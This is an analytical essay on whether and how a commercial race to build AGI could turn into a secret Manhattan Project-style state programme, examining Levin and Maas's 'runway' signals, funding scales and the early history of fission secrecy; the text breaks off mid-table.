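# The Manhattan Project analogy for AGI: when a race would become a secret state programme, and what would signal it

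## The question and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would be at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it, and the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a strategic matter. Writers often compare this competition with the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The comparison raises the question of when a commercial and national race to build AGI would become a secret state programme, and what an outsider would see if it did.

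In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas, two researchers in politics and law, asked how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of a crash programme, in which a state spends very heavily to reach a technical goal years sooner than it otherwise would. They used "runway" to mean the period when the theory is complete enough for a crash programme to achieve AGI within several years, and proposed six classes of signal that this period has begun.

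Misjudging this can do harm in either direction. Levin and Maas worried that democracies might overlook the signs while an authoritarian state secretly began a sprint, their word for a crash programme on the runway. They also worried that a government that thinks it can sprint to AGI may reason that its rival can too, and start at once on uncertain evidence. The bomb project is an uncomfortable precedent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several of its scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the project's lack of caution.

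### Terms

Official documents do not always use "AGI" in the sense given above. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people at every kind of thinking, and that would outdo even the most brilliant person whatever the task. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same commission, repeats that definition. The requirement to surpass the sharpest minds brings it close to superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task.

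One reason people blur the two is that a human-level AI would be superhuman in many areas from the start. Levin and Maas point out that it would keep all the advantages computers already have, so a system able to understand English at high-school level could also memorise the whole of Wikipedia. The other reason is recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good enough at AI research could help design its successor, which would be better at research and could design a still better one, and so on. Whether that loop would run quickly is disputed, but it already figures in policy proposals. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build the next one, according to an Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

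Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba work close to the same level. Above all, these companies need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. According to Luong's paper, the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4, and Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, roughly a thirtieth as much. Compute matters for the comparison with the bomb because a government can buy it. Researchers have found that performance improves fairly predictably as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as scaling laws, though Luong also reports diminishing returns. If the pattern holds all the way to AGI, a government can make progress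 towards it by spending more money.

### The Manhattan Project in brief

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946, after a modest start in 1939. The United States led it, with Britain and Canada as partners, and Major General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed it. Part of the motive was fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. The project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost almost $2 billion at the time. More than nine-tenths of that was spent on building factories and producing fissile material, and less than a tenth on the weapons themselves. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that the bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, a new town in New Mexico that appeared on no map, and that families arrived there by train under code names. In August 1945 the United States dropped two of the bombs on Japan.

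### Three claims inside one analogy

Someone who speaks of a Manhattan Project for AI may mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that its development resembles that of the bomb, or that a state should launch such a project. None of these claims implies the others.

In practice, claims that the AI race resembles the Manhattan Project appear alongside proposals to copy it. Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, found the nuclear comparison everywhere in government rhetoric and the press. One of her examples is the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", which is a claim of resemblance, or at least a slogan that implies one. Another is the US-China commission, which in 2024 recommended a policy, "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation had little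 detail, and Tong noted in the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

Other writers slide from claiming that AI is dangerous to claiming that the state should or will take control of it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, starts from the premise that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that it cannot stay in private hands. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that "somewhere around 26/27" officials in Washington will ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project, and that the national security state will then get heavily involved. In the same passage he predicts that they will recognise AI as the most important security challenge since the atomic bomb, and this danger makes the programme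 look inevitable.

But many people accept the danger and reject the policy. The physicist Max Tegmark called the commission's proposal a "suicide race" within a day or so of its release (Tegmark (2024), *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his co-authors wrote in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan-style push wrongly "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", as Fortune (2025) reported. They argued that hostile states would take countermeasures and that the project would undermine the stability it was supposed to secure. Gibbons mentions people who use the nuclear comparison to support nearly the reverse of a crash programme, something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

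Other objections to the policy do not depend on AI being a weapon. An article in Lawfare opposes secret, centralised AGI development because it would concentrate power and feed public suspicion. It cites nuclear power as a warning, because the technology lost public trust, partly through its association with the bomb, despite only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for state control.

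Asking when a race to build AGI would become a secret state programme means asking how closely that race resembles the Manhattan Project. A government that believes the resemblance is close then has to decide what to do about it. If officials accept a recommendation to start such a programme and act on it, they make the resemblance closer. Knowing how dangerous AI is would not settle either the question of resemblance or the question of policy.

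### Five features of a Manhattan-style programme

Testing whether an AGI programme resembles the Manhattan Project requires specific features to compare. Five seem to matter most: state direction, scale of funding, urgency, secrecy, and a single defined goal. Each is a matter of degree, and a programme can have some without the others. Apollo, the American moon programme, was a state-led, expensive and urgent crash programme, but it was not Manhattan-style because it was public.

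State direction of AI labs ranges from buying their products, through contracts and security rules, to outright command. The middle of that range is called soft nationalisation, meaning growing state control over private labs without state ownership. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible "US National Project", which might centralise all domestic frontier development, champion one developer, or take another form. Levin and Maas add clandestine support for private companies, which might leave their offices and staff looking much as they did before.

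The purpose of state control also matters. At the end of November 2026 private companies still ran the American race, and Amodei was suggesting that the government should have the authority to block training runs or releases. A state that used this power would be directing AI development quite heavily, but it would be slowing development down, not running a crash programme. The same controls could be used for either purpose, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a national project that had centralised all development would find it easier to halt.

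Levin and Maas measure scale by share of national income. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak. In 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year. Levin and Maas considered a programme of roughly that size to be effectively beyond the private sector. But Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, more than four times that amount. The comparison is inexact because the same data centres also serve paying customers, but it still shows that size alone no longer distinguishes a state programme from a commercial boom.

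Urgency means paying extra to save time. Levin and Maas describe it loosely as shortening a path of a decade or more to about three and a half years (the Manhattan Project) or at most eight (Apollo). Companies also hurry, so a state would stand out more clearly if it paid for speed where no customer would, for example by building several expensive plants at once while expecting most of them to be useless.

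A project can hide its existence, purpose, size, methods or results. Frontier labs already hide many of their methods. Luong explains that they guard training know-how, infrastructure design and the composition of their data as trade secrets because these are competitive advantages. But the labs advertise their existence and sell their results. For Levin and Maas, the essential likenesses to the Manhattan Project are massive funding and strategic urgency, not physical seclusion. They argue that an AGI programme could spread over many sites because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments do. An entirely public programme with both massive funding and strategic urgency would qualify. But a definition meant for outsiders trying to detect a programme has to include at least some secrecy, because they would not need signals to find one that was publicly announced.

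The analogy is weakest on the single defined goal. A bomb can be tested by detonating it, but there is no agreed test for AGI, and governments don't use consistent terms for it. Luong explains that Chinese documents use 通用人工智能, often translated as "artificial general intelligence", to mean broadly capable AI, without equating it with human intelligence. The aims attached to the term include higher manufacturing productivity. A government could therefore spend heavily on AI for years without outsiders being able to tell whether AGI was the aim, and even the officials paying for it might disagree about that.

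### What makes an observation a signal

An observation is a signal of a secret programme if it is more likely when such a programme exists than when it does not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio. Take the probability of the observation if there is a programme, and divide it by the probability of the same observation if there isn't one. A ratio of 1 means that the observation is no help. A ratio above 1 should raise an observer's confidence that the programme exists, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. The rule for combining the ratio with what the observer believed beforehand is a multiplication:

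*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain state has a secret AGI programme, or odds of 1 to 19, and then notices that several well-known researchers there have stopped publishing. This would be perhaps 80% likely if a programme had recruited them, but it might be 40% likely even without one, because companies keep trade secrets. Dividing 80% by 40% gives a ratio of 2, which doubles her odds to 2 to 19 and raises her estimate to a little under 10%.

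Now suppose she learns instead that the same researchers and their families have moved to a closed government site. Perhaps 30% of secret programmes would involve such a move, but without a programme the chance is more like 1%. The ratio is 30, so the odds become 30 to 19 and her estimate rises to about 61%. Under a secret programme, the move was less probable than the silence, but it is much stronger evidence because little else would explain it.

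The rule excludes some tempting signals, such as the word "superintelligence" in American government documents. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in official correspondence, reports and policy documents. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, at least until a later act replaces it. An American memo about superintelligence may well concern an ordinary chatbot, so the term by itself has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

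A lack of rumours can also be evidence. In 2020 Levin and Maas reasoned that a secret American or Chinese commitment to AGI would presumably have sparked persistent rumours, and they knew of no credible sources raising the suspicion. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely such a programme would be to leak. Suppose there is a 95% chance of no rumours when no programme exists. If only 30% of secret programmes would produce no rumours, the likelihood ratio is about 0.3 and the analyst's 5% estimate falls below 2%. If 90% would produce none, the ratio is about 0.95 and her estimate hardly changes. A lack of rumours is therefore weakest as evidence about the best-hidden programmes.

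In real cases nobody knows these probabilities, and the observations are rarely independent. Fierce commercial competition would lead companies both to spend more and to publish less, so an analyst who multiplied the ratios for spending and secrecy would count one cause twice. Analysts can also easily confuse signals of a runway with signals of a programme, though either can exist without the other. For example, a state can launch a programme without a runway because its advisers have misjudged the science.

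Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. The history of the bomb and of other large state projects shows what such programmes looked like from outside, but there are only a few cases. Measurements of AI progress and spending help show whether more money would speed up progress, and so whether there is a runway. The record of what the American, Chinese and other governments have ordered, funded and signed is the most direct evidence of state direction, but it leaves out whatever they have kept secret. Detection studies estimate how large a hidden project could grow before its electricity use, chips or missing scientists revealed it. Researchers use models, simulation games and forecasts to explore how states might behave in a race, and the results depend on the assumptions they choose. Studies of centralised development examine what would change for states and labs once a programme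 had begun.

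## The argument of Levin and Maas

Levin and Maas wrote their paper for a 2020 workshop on how to evaluate progress in AI. They start from the fact that money speeds up research on some problems and does very little for others.

### Surface area

Levin and Maas's main example is an imaginary bomb project that starts ten years early. In 1932 the US government could have spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics, and it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature for anyone to know what to buy. The wartime project could give its engineers separate jobs, such as enriching uranium, working out the metallurgy and designing explosive lenses (shaped charges that squeeze the bomb's core).

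Levin and Maas call this divisibility the surface area of a problem, a term they take from a guide to alignment research by Abram Demski. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each dependent on the one before, and only a few people may be capable of making them. So hiring thousands more PhDs won't help much. As the theory improves, the problem breaks up into pieces that different teams can work on at the same time, and it becomes possible to "buy progress".

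Levin and Maas imagine a scale for AGI. At one end is the situation before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, when nobody had formulated the problem and money would have made almost no difference. At the other end, researchers have answered every scientific question and only need to build some hardware, feed in the data, or perhaps just reassign existing supercomputers. The runway starts somewhere in between, at the point where Manhattan Project levels of spending would bring success within several years. In 2020 they did not claim to know how far along this scale the field was.

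Under this definition, the runway depends on the budget as well as the science. A state that could spend ten times as much as the Manhattan Project cost, relative to the size of its economy, might be able to sprint from an earlier point on the scale.

### How much time money can buy

Levin and Maas give no formula, but a simple one makes their idea more precise. Suppose that yearly progress is proportional to yearly resources raised to a power λ (lambda), where λ is between 0 and 1. If the remaining work would take *T₀* years at the present budget, then multiplying the budget by *k* reduces the time to

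*T = T₀ / k^λ*

If λ is 0, extra money has no effect. If λ is 1, ten times the money gives ten times the speed. The table shows how values in between affect a project that would otherwise take ten years. These values are illustrative, not measured.

| λ | Time with 10 times the budget | Time with 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.8 | 1.6 years | 3 months |

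To finish in three and a half years, as the Manhattan Project did, a state would need a λ of about 0.46 with a tenfold budget, or about 0.23 with a hundredfold budget. To finish in eight years, as Apollo did, it would need a λ of only about 0.1 with a tenfold budget. The same field could therefore be ready for an Apollo but far from ready for a Manhattan Project. The required λ also rises with the distance to AGI. If AGI were thirty years away at the present budget, finishing in three and a half years on ten times the money would take a λ of about 0.93, which leaves almost no room for waste.

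The formula also implies that hurrying raises total spending by a factor of *k^(1−λ)*, because the state spends *k* times as much each year but for fewer years. With a tenfold budget and a λ of 0.5, the project costs about 3.2 times as much as it would at the slower pace. With a λ of 0.2, it costs 6.3 times as much and finishes less than four years sooner. A company would find that expense hard to justify to its shareholders, but a government that fears a rival might accept it.

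The economist Charles Jones uses an exponent of the same kind in his models of economic growth, where the number of new ideas per year is proportional to *L^λ × A^φ*. *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of existing ideas. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas because researchers duplicate one another's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The other exponent, φ (phi), captures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. It affects how long the slow path takes, but not how many times shorter the fast path is. Ten times as many researchers shorten the path by a factor of 10^λ, whatever φ is.

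However, Jones's *L* is a number of people, while a government would start with money. Part of a sudden tenfold budget increase would go to higher salaries for the limited number of people who can do the research. λ is therefore likely to be lower for money than for researchers, unless the state can spend most of the money on something suppliers can produce in bulk.

The formula also overstates how much a sprint helps, because it assumes that money speeds up every part of the work. Suppose that four of the ten years consist of steps that must happen in order and that no budget can shorten. Then even if λ is 1 for everything else, a tenfold budget still leaves 4.6 years of work, and no budget could bring the total below four. The situation was like this in 1932, when the missing steps were theoretical.

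### How large a sprint would be

Levin and Maas give two rough measures of the size of a sprint. One is the 0.4% of GDP already mentioned, or about $80 billion a year in 2020. The other is 10 to 100 times the spending on existing projects. At the time, the two roughly agreed. No AI lab had multibillion-dollar annual funding, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI the year before was $1 billion spread over several years, so a hundredfold increase on a project of about $1 billion a year would have come close to the GDP figure.

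Ten times one company's spending and 0.4% of GDP are no longer similar sums. Luong's figure of at least $350 billion for four companies in 2025 averages nearly $90 billion per company, and ten times that would be close to $900 billion a year. But 0.4% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion is only about $120 billion. If a state added $120 billion to the $350 billion that companies were already spending, *k* would be about 1.3, and with a λ of 0.5 a ten-year path would shrink to about 8.6 years. This calculation is crude, because the companies spend much of their money on serving existing customers and a state might merge efforts that now duplicate one another. Still, it suggests that a sum that would have transformed the field in 2020 might now make a modest difference.

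Levin and Maas argue that if policymakers understood what AGI could do, they would fund it more like a weapon than a scientific project. They compare the atomic bomb and the moon landing with large scientific projects that had lower strategic stakes. The annual costs of these projects were less than $33 million for the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, about $400 million in 2020 dollars for the Human Genome Project, and a projected figure of just under $2 billion for the ITER fusion reactor. Even the International Space Station took only $11–15 billion a year. Governments pay more when they see a military advantage. The F-35 fighter is projected to cost the United States around $16 billion a year for 60 years. By comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took an estimated $12 million of compute to train, which is less than the price of one F-35's full load of missiles plus the pilot's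 helmet.

The comparison makes that plausible, but it rests on very few cases. Levin and Maas call the sample limited, and both of their examples of a sprint are American.

Treating the Manhattan Project and Apollo as the same kind of effort also obscures important differences between them. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend Apollo as the better model because it drew on the whole of society, whereas they consider the Manhattan Project too narrowly focused. Both would count as sprints, because the definition requires money and urgency but not secrecy. Evidence that a sprint is feasible therefore doesn't show whether it would be secret.

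### Three scenarios

Levin and Maas consider three possibilities. In 2020 they thought the most likely was that a runway lies ahead, but that researchers need to do more basic science before they reach it. Human-level thought might depend on basic operations that nobody has discovered yet. If so, the impressive progress of the 2010s would not mean that larger versions of the same systems could reach AGI.

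The field may also have been on the runway already without most people realising. Perhaps GPT-3 fell short of human-level performance mainly because it was too small. Getting to AGI would then require far more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and compute. It would also require solving some theoretical problems, of the kind that a large, well-paid staff can be expected to handle. AGI might arrive with GPT-5 or with GPT-12. If the field was on the runway, either the American and Chinese governments had failed to see that they could overtake OpenAI by spending heavily, or at least one of them had seen it and started a project in secret.

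The remaining possibility was that there would never be a runway. Computers and software might become more than adequate for AGI while one idea was still missing. Somebody in mathematics or neuroscience might then supply it, and existing machines could run the result at almost no extra cost. The problem's surface area would stay small until it was solved, so a giant budget would never be much use.

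Levin and Maas admit that nobody could establish this last scenario in advance, because the proof would be the sudden arrival of AGI. They think it would be surprising, though, since the Manhattan Project, Apollo, LIGO, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all needed large-scale engineering. This argument is weak because they picked those projects for their size, so the projects were bound to need a lot of engineering. Including public-key cryptography, which a handful of people invented in the 1970s with very little money, would have weakened their case. The list shows that many important goals have had something like a runway, but not how often important goals lack one.

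Levin and Maas make a better case that the runway had not yet begun. They cite Martin and Halina, two scholars of the history and philosophy of science, to support the view that basic research on AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project. They also point to the behaviour of well-informed people. Hardly any leading lab claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI, and even OpenAI, the lab most committed to scaling, avoided strong public claims that scaling would be enough. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year, so a lab that could convince them AGI was close should have been able to raise far more money than any lab had. Levin and Maas also knew of no credible rumours of a state project. The simplest explanation was that all these people thought AGI was still out of reach, and that they were right.

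The shared inaction of labs, investors and governments is reasonable evidence against a runway, but it is weaker than it looks. These groups read the same papers and talk to one another, so their inaction was closer to one opinion than to several independent ones. And if a shortage of money in 2020 was evidence against a runway, the large investments since then must be some evidence for one, though limited, because investors may also expect good profits from AI that falls well short of AGI.

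### Why governments might change course abruptly

In 2020 the American and Chinese governments were mostly interested in AI below human level, and Levin and Maas saw little sign that either feared a surprise from the other. This made international cooperation fairly easy to support. A state that broke an agreement would gain modest near-term advantages, such as better cyberwarfare tools, while the large reward of AGI was distant and uncertain.

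Levin and Maas warn that the present calm could give people who work on AI governance false confidence. It may last only as long as each government believes that no amount of money would let it sprint to AGI. Once basic research has produced a workable roadmap, enough money would make a sprint possible. Levin and Maas say that states would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race whatever the other does. This incentive, together with the fear that a rival had already concluded that a sprint was possible, would put pressure even on states that had never wanted AGI for aggressive purposes.

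Levin and Maas expect damage beyond the race itself. Rushed projects might neglect safety, and governments might disrupt ordinary research by suddenly changing their rules on immigration, intellectual property or exports.

Levin and Maas limit their claim that all this would be sudden to the case where a sprint depends mainly on a few theoretical breakthroughs "instead of smoothly-scaling inputs". But in the scenario where the field is already on the runway, the inputs do scale smoothly. Each larger model would give officials a little more reason to think that AGI was within reach, and there might be no single discovery that changed their minds. The argument for an abrupt change is therefore stronger for a runway that opens with a discovery than for one that consists of scaling.

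In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects the gradual version, in which a consensus forms among scientists, executives and officials as they see results confirm the extrapolations. He sees the same pattern in the history of the bomb, where most people dismissed the early warnings, many of the sceptical scientists changed their minds as experimental results arrived, and the government acted once a majority of them believed a bomb was close.

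These two views can be reconciled, because a government either funds a crash programme or doesn't. The estimated time needed might fall gradually from twelve years to eight and then to five, but no programme would start until the estimate was short enough for some president to fund one. Gradual evidence could therefore lead to an abrupt decision. The two views still differ in how much warning an outsider would get. If one breakthrough opens the runway, a sprint could follow within months, but if opinion shifts slowly, there should be years of speeches, budget requests and public arguments first.

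### The six signals

Levin and Maas propose six classes of signal that the surface area of AGI has grown large enough for a sprint.

The most basic requirement is a list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI if each were solved separately. Without it, a government has no sensible way to divide a large budget among teams. Making the list would also require a clearer goal, comparable to detonating a bomb or landing on the moon. The list need not be perfect, but planners would have to know roughly what order the problems must be solved in.

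A clear estimate of the production function would also count as a signal. Levin and Maas borrow the term from a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, who asked how far AI performance scales with training time, data, compute and other things money can buy. With a good estimate, a government could decide how much to spend on hardware and how much on algorithms or data, and it would know λ from the illustration above before committing itself. Knowing λ would not be enough to create a runway, though, because the estimate might show that returns fall off steeply, which would be a reason to stay out.

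Capital intensiveness is the degree to which progress depends on equipment and software rather than scientific talent. A state can keep buying computers as long as factories can make them, but doubling the number of first-rate researchers will not reliably double the number of theoretical advances. The more progress depends on things a state can buy in quantity, the closer λ gets to 1.

Levin and Maas include parallelism because large projects always run into obstacles that nobody foresaw. Suppose a bottleneck has only one known approach, which has a 30% chance of working within two years. If there were five independent approaches, each with the same chance, a state that funded all five would have an 83% chance that at least one succeeded in that time. The extra funding reduces the risk of failure much less if all five depend on the same mistaken idea, or if the project can't start on one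 problem until it has solved another.

Slow experiments limit how much progress money can buy, so fast feedback is another signal. If each result determines what to try next, a team can run only 42 month-long tests in three and a half years, but nearly 1,300 day-long ones. Levin and Maas give the example of systems that need lengthy training in the physical world, where progress can't go faster than real time.

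Levin and Maas's last signal is the behaviour of labs, investors and governments, from which outsiders can try to infer what these actors know that the public doesn't. If scientists at a top lab admit that they wouldn't know how to spend a much larger budget, the surface area is probably still small. If a lab suddenly seeks and receives vastly more money, it has probably found a use for it. A government might reveal its judgement by making its AI policy more nationalistic, or by funding new partnerships with companies without explaining why.

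These signals overlap. In a field where compute drives progress, the production function is easier to estimate, progress is more capital-intensive, and experiments may well be quick to run. An analyst who saw all three signals in such a field would have evidence of only one underlying fact, that compute drives progress there.

If larger models are all it takes to reach AGI, there is a runway even though nobody has a list of sub-problems or understands what general intelligence consists of. Levin and Maas could answer that a plan to scale up is itself a short roadmap. That seems fair, but it means the absence of a detailed roadmap can't rule out a runway. Their demand for a better theory of AGI would also be too strict in this scenario, which is the one that would have alarmed them most in 2020.

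### How well the argument stands up

Levin and Maas concede that their criteria are vague. They set no thresholds and do not say what to conclude when some signals are present and others are missing. They argue that if the criteria were fully concrete, it would already be clear how close the runway is. They leave the details to future work by AGI theorists, managers of large scientific projects, and policymakers who would have to judge a real roadmap.

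The excuse covers only part of the problem, because someone can set a threshold without knowing whether the field has reached it. In the illustration above, with ten years of work left and a tenfold budget, a Manhattan-speed sprint needs a λ of about 0.46. They can write that down first and then look for evidence about λ. Levin has kept working on the measurement problem. Yorktown Institute's *John-Clark Levin*, a short profile, describes him as head of research for the futurist Ray Kurzweil, responsible for work on timelines and roadmaps to AGI.

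Five of the six signals concern feasibility, which is a more serious limitation for anyone trying to detect a secret programme. Roadmaps, production functions, capital intensiveness, parallelism and feedback speed help to show whether a sprint would work. They are evidence that a programme exists only to the extent that governments notice the opportunity and take it. Only the sixth signal, the behaviour of key actors, could reveal a programme directly, and Levin and Maas mainly treat it as a clue to what governments and labs believe about the runway.

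It is also the easiest signal to misread. A lab may raise a huge sum because its competitor did, and officials may then take both deals as proof that insiders know something, when everyone involved could be copying someone else. A government hiding a programme will try to behave as usual. Money passed quietly to private companies may be the best trace available, but governments also have ordinary reasons to keep defence contracts secret.

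A couple of weeks before Levin and Maas released their paper, Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*, which separates the question of a programme's existence from that of its feasibility. In late October 2025, the estimate from 89 forecasters was 22 November 2027. This is a more definite answer than the six signals allow, but it covers only a launch that somebody eventually finds out about, because a forecast can't be scored against a programme that stays hidden.

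Governments can also get the science wrong. Levin and Maas think this has already happened once, with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983–1993, and may happen again. They respond that even if states attempted ten sprints and nine were premature, the tenth would make the scenario worth taking seriously. That is a sound reason to study runways. But in that case, nine of the ten programmes would be under way when the feasibility signals, read correctly, indicated no runway, so an observer who relied on those signals would miss most of the programmes.

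People were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI well before anyone could show that one would work. Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 that such calls were "thick on the ground". One of their examples is Ron Brachman, a former director of DARPA's work on cognitive systems, who said at a conference that building an AI with the competence of a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. At the same conference, DARPA announced that it would invest $2 billion in AI over five years. That is $400 million a year, or one two-hundredth of the sum that Levin and Maas had in mind. An official who uses the phrase may not have in mind the scale or the scientific readiness that it ought to imply.

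Measuring the distance to the runway could also do harm. If researchers published a credible measure showing that AGI was within reach, they might start the race they were worried about. Levin and Maas recognise this danger, known as an information hazard, but judge that the benefits are probably greater. A shared measure would help democratic governments estimate whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun, and it could motivate them to work together to stop the rival from succeeding first. It would also give everyone else time to take precautions. Levin and Maas prefer open discussion to governments "groping privately for answers".

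Their reply is convincing as long as the measure shows that the runway is still some way off. Officials tempted to start too early would have a public reason to wait, and they could expect their rivals to see the same figures. When that changes, publishing the measure becomes dangerous. Levin and Maas hope that it could act as a "fire alarm" for AGI, a phrase they take from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Everybody who hears a fire alarm knows that everybody else has heard it too, which helps people leave a building together. But if two rivals each fear that the other will move first, the alarm would remove any hope that the other side hadn't noticed, and by Levin and Maas's own reasoning this is when a state would sprint. Keeping the measure private would not solve the problem if governments are making their own estimates anyway. The case for publishing is therefore strongest early on,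 while there is still time to agree on what to do when the alarm goes off.

Researchers' choice of words may matter as well as their numbers. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), Maas reviewed the metaphors and analogies people use for AI and how these affect policy. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) counts 55 analogies in the review, which Maas sorts into five categories. He doesn't think any one comparison is the correct one. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, he argues that policymakers should choose their terms carefully because those terms could determine the shape of AI policy. If he is right, the risk of setting off a race begins with the language people use, rather than with a published measure. Officials who get used to speaking of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI may come to think of AGI as something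 a state can and should sprint towards, whatever the evidence about the runway.

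## How the atomic bomb became a secret state programme, and who noticed

Levin and Maas imagine a bomb project started too early, in 1932, the year James Chadwick discovered the neutron, an uncharged particle that can easily enter an atomic nucleus. By the autumn of 1942 the US Army was acquiring land for bomb factories. Most of the science that made such a project feasible came between December 1938 and mid-1941, and physicists published the first part of it openly.

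### An open discovery and a failed pact

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission, and he published the result almost at once. A single fission releases a tiny amount of energy, so a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that cause more than one further fission. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the chain reaction in 1933. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) names only one other person who had the idea in the next six years. Then, within about a week of the news of fission, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently.

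Szilard had wanted secrecy from the start. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the chain reaction secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists working in the dangerous area share results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because the reactions he then had in mind would not have worked.

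Szilard tried again from New York in early 1939. His letters and cables with Joliot show that his first approach was tentative. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot in Paris that some physicists were discussing whether to stop publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

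Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia University, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, but Joliot refused about a week later.

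*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, attributes the French refusal to a single letter that had reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart found more reasons. The French believed in open science, needed discoveries to attract funding, and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They had also seen a mistaken American news release that made it seem the main result was already public. Later in April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would work only if it included every laboratory capable of studying the question.

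On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. A physicist in Britain warned his government, scientists in Germany wrote to two ministries, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes. That may be right, but these were small research programmes, and keeping the estimate secret would probably have delayed them by months rather than years, because other people were having the same ideas. Three people had just thought of the chain reaction within a week, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

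When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *World War II* quotes the French physicist Lew Kowarski as saying that his team and Fermi's had had "a kind of collaboration by publication" until then. American journals kept publishing fission research for most of another year. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send him any paper on uranium before printing it. Within weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without any government involvement. Authors gave up their claims to credit only temporarily. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s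 in which three leading physicists debated when to publish secret work.

### A small committee

Szilard had also been trying to interest the US government. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter about uranium to President Roosevelt, and an intermediary delivered it in October. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The table combines figures from Smyth and Ord.

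| Period | American money | People |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000, for materials such as graphite | A committee of three officials, with visiting physicists |
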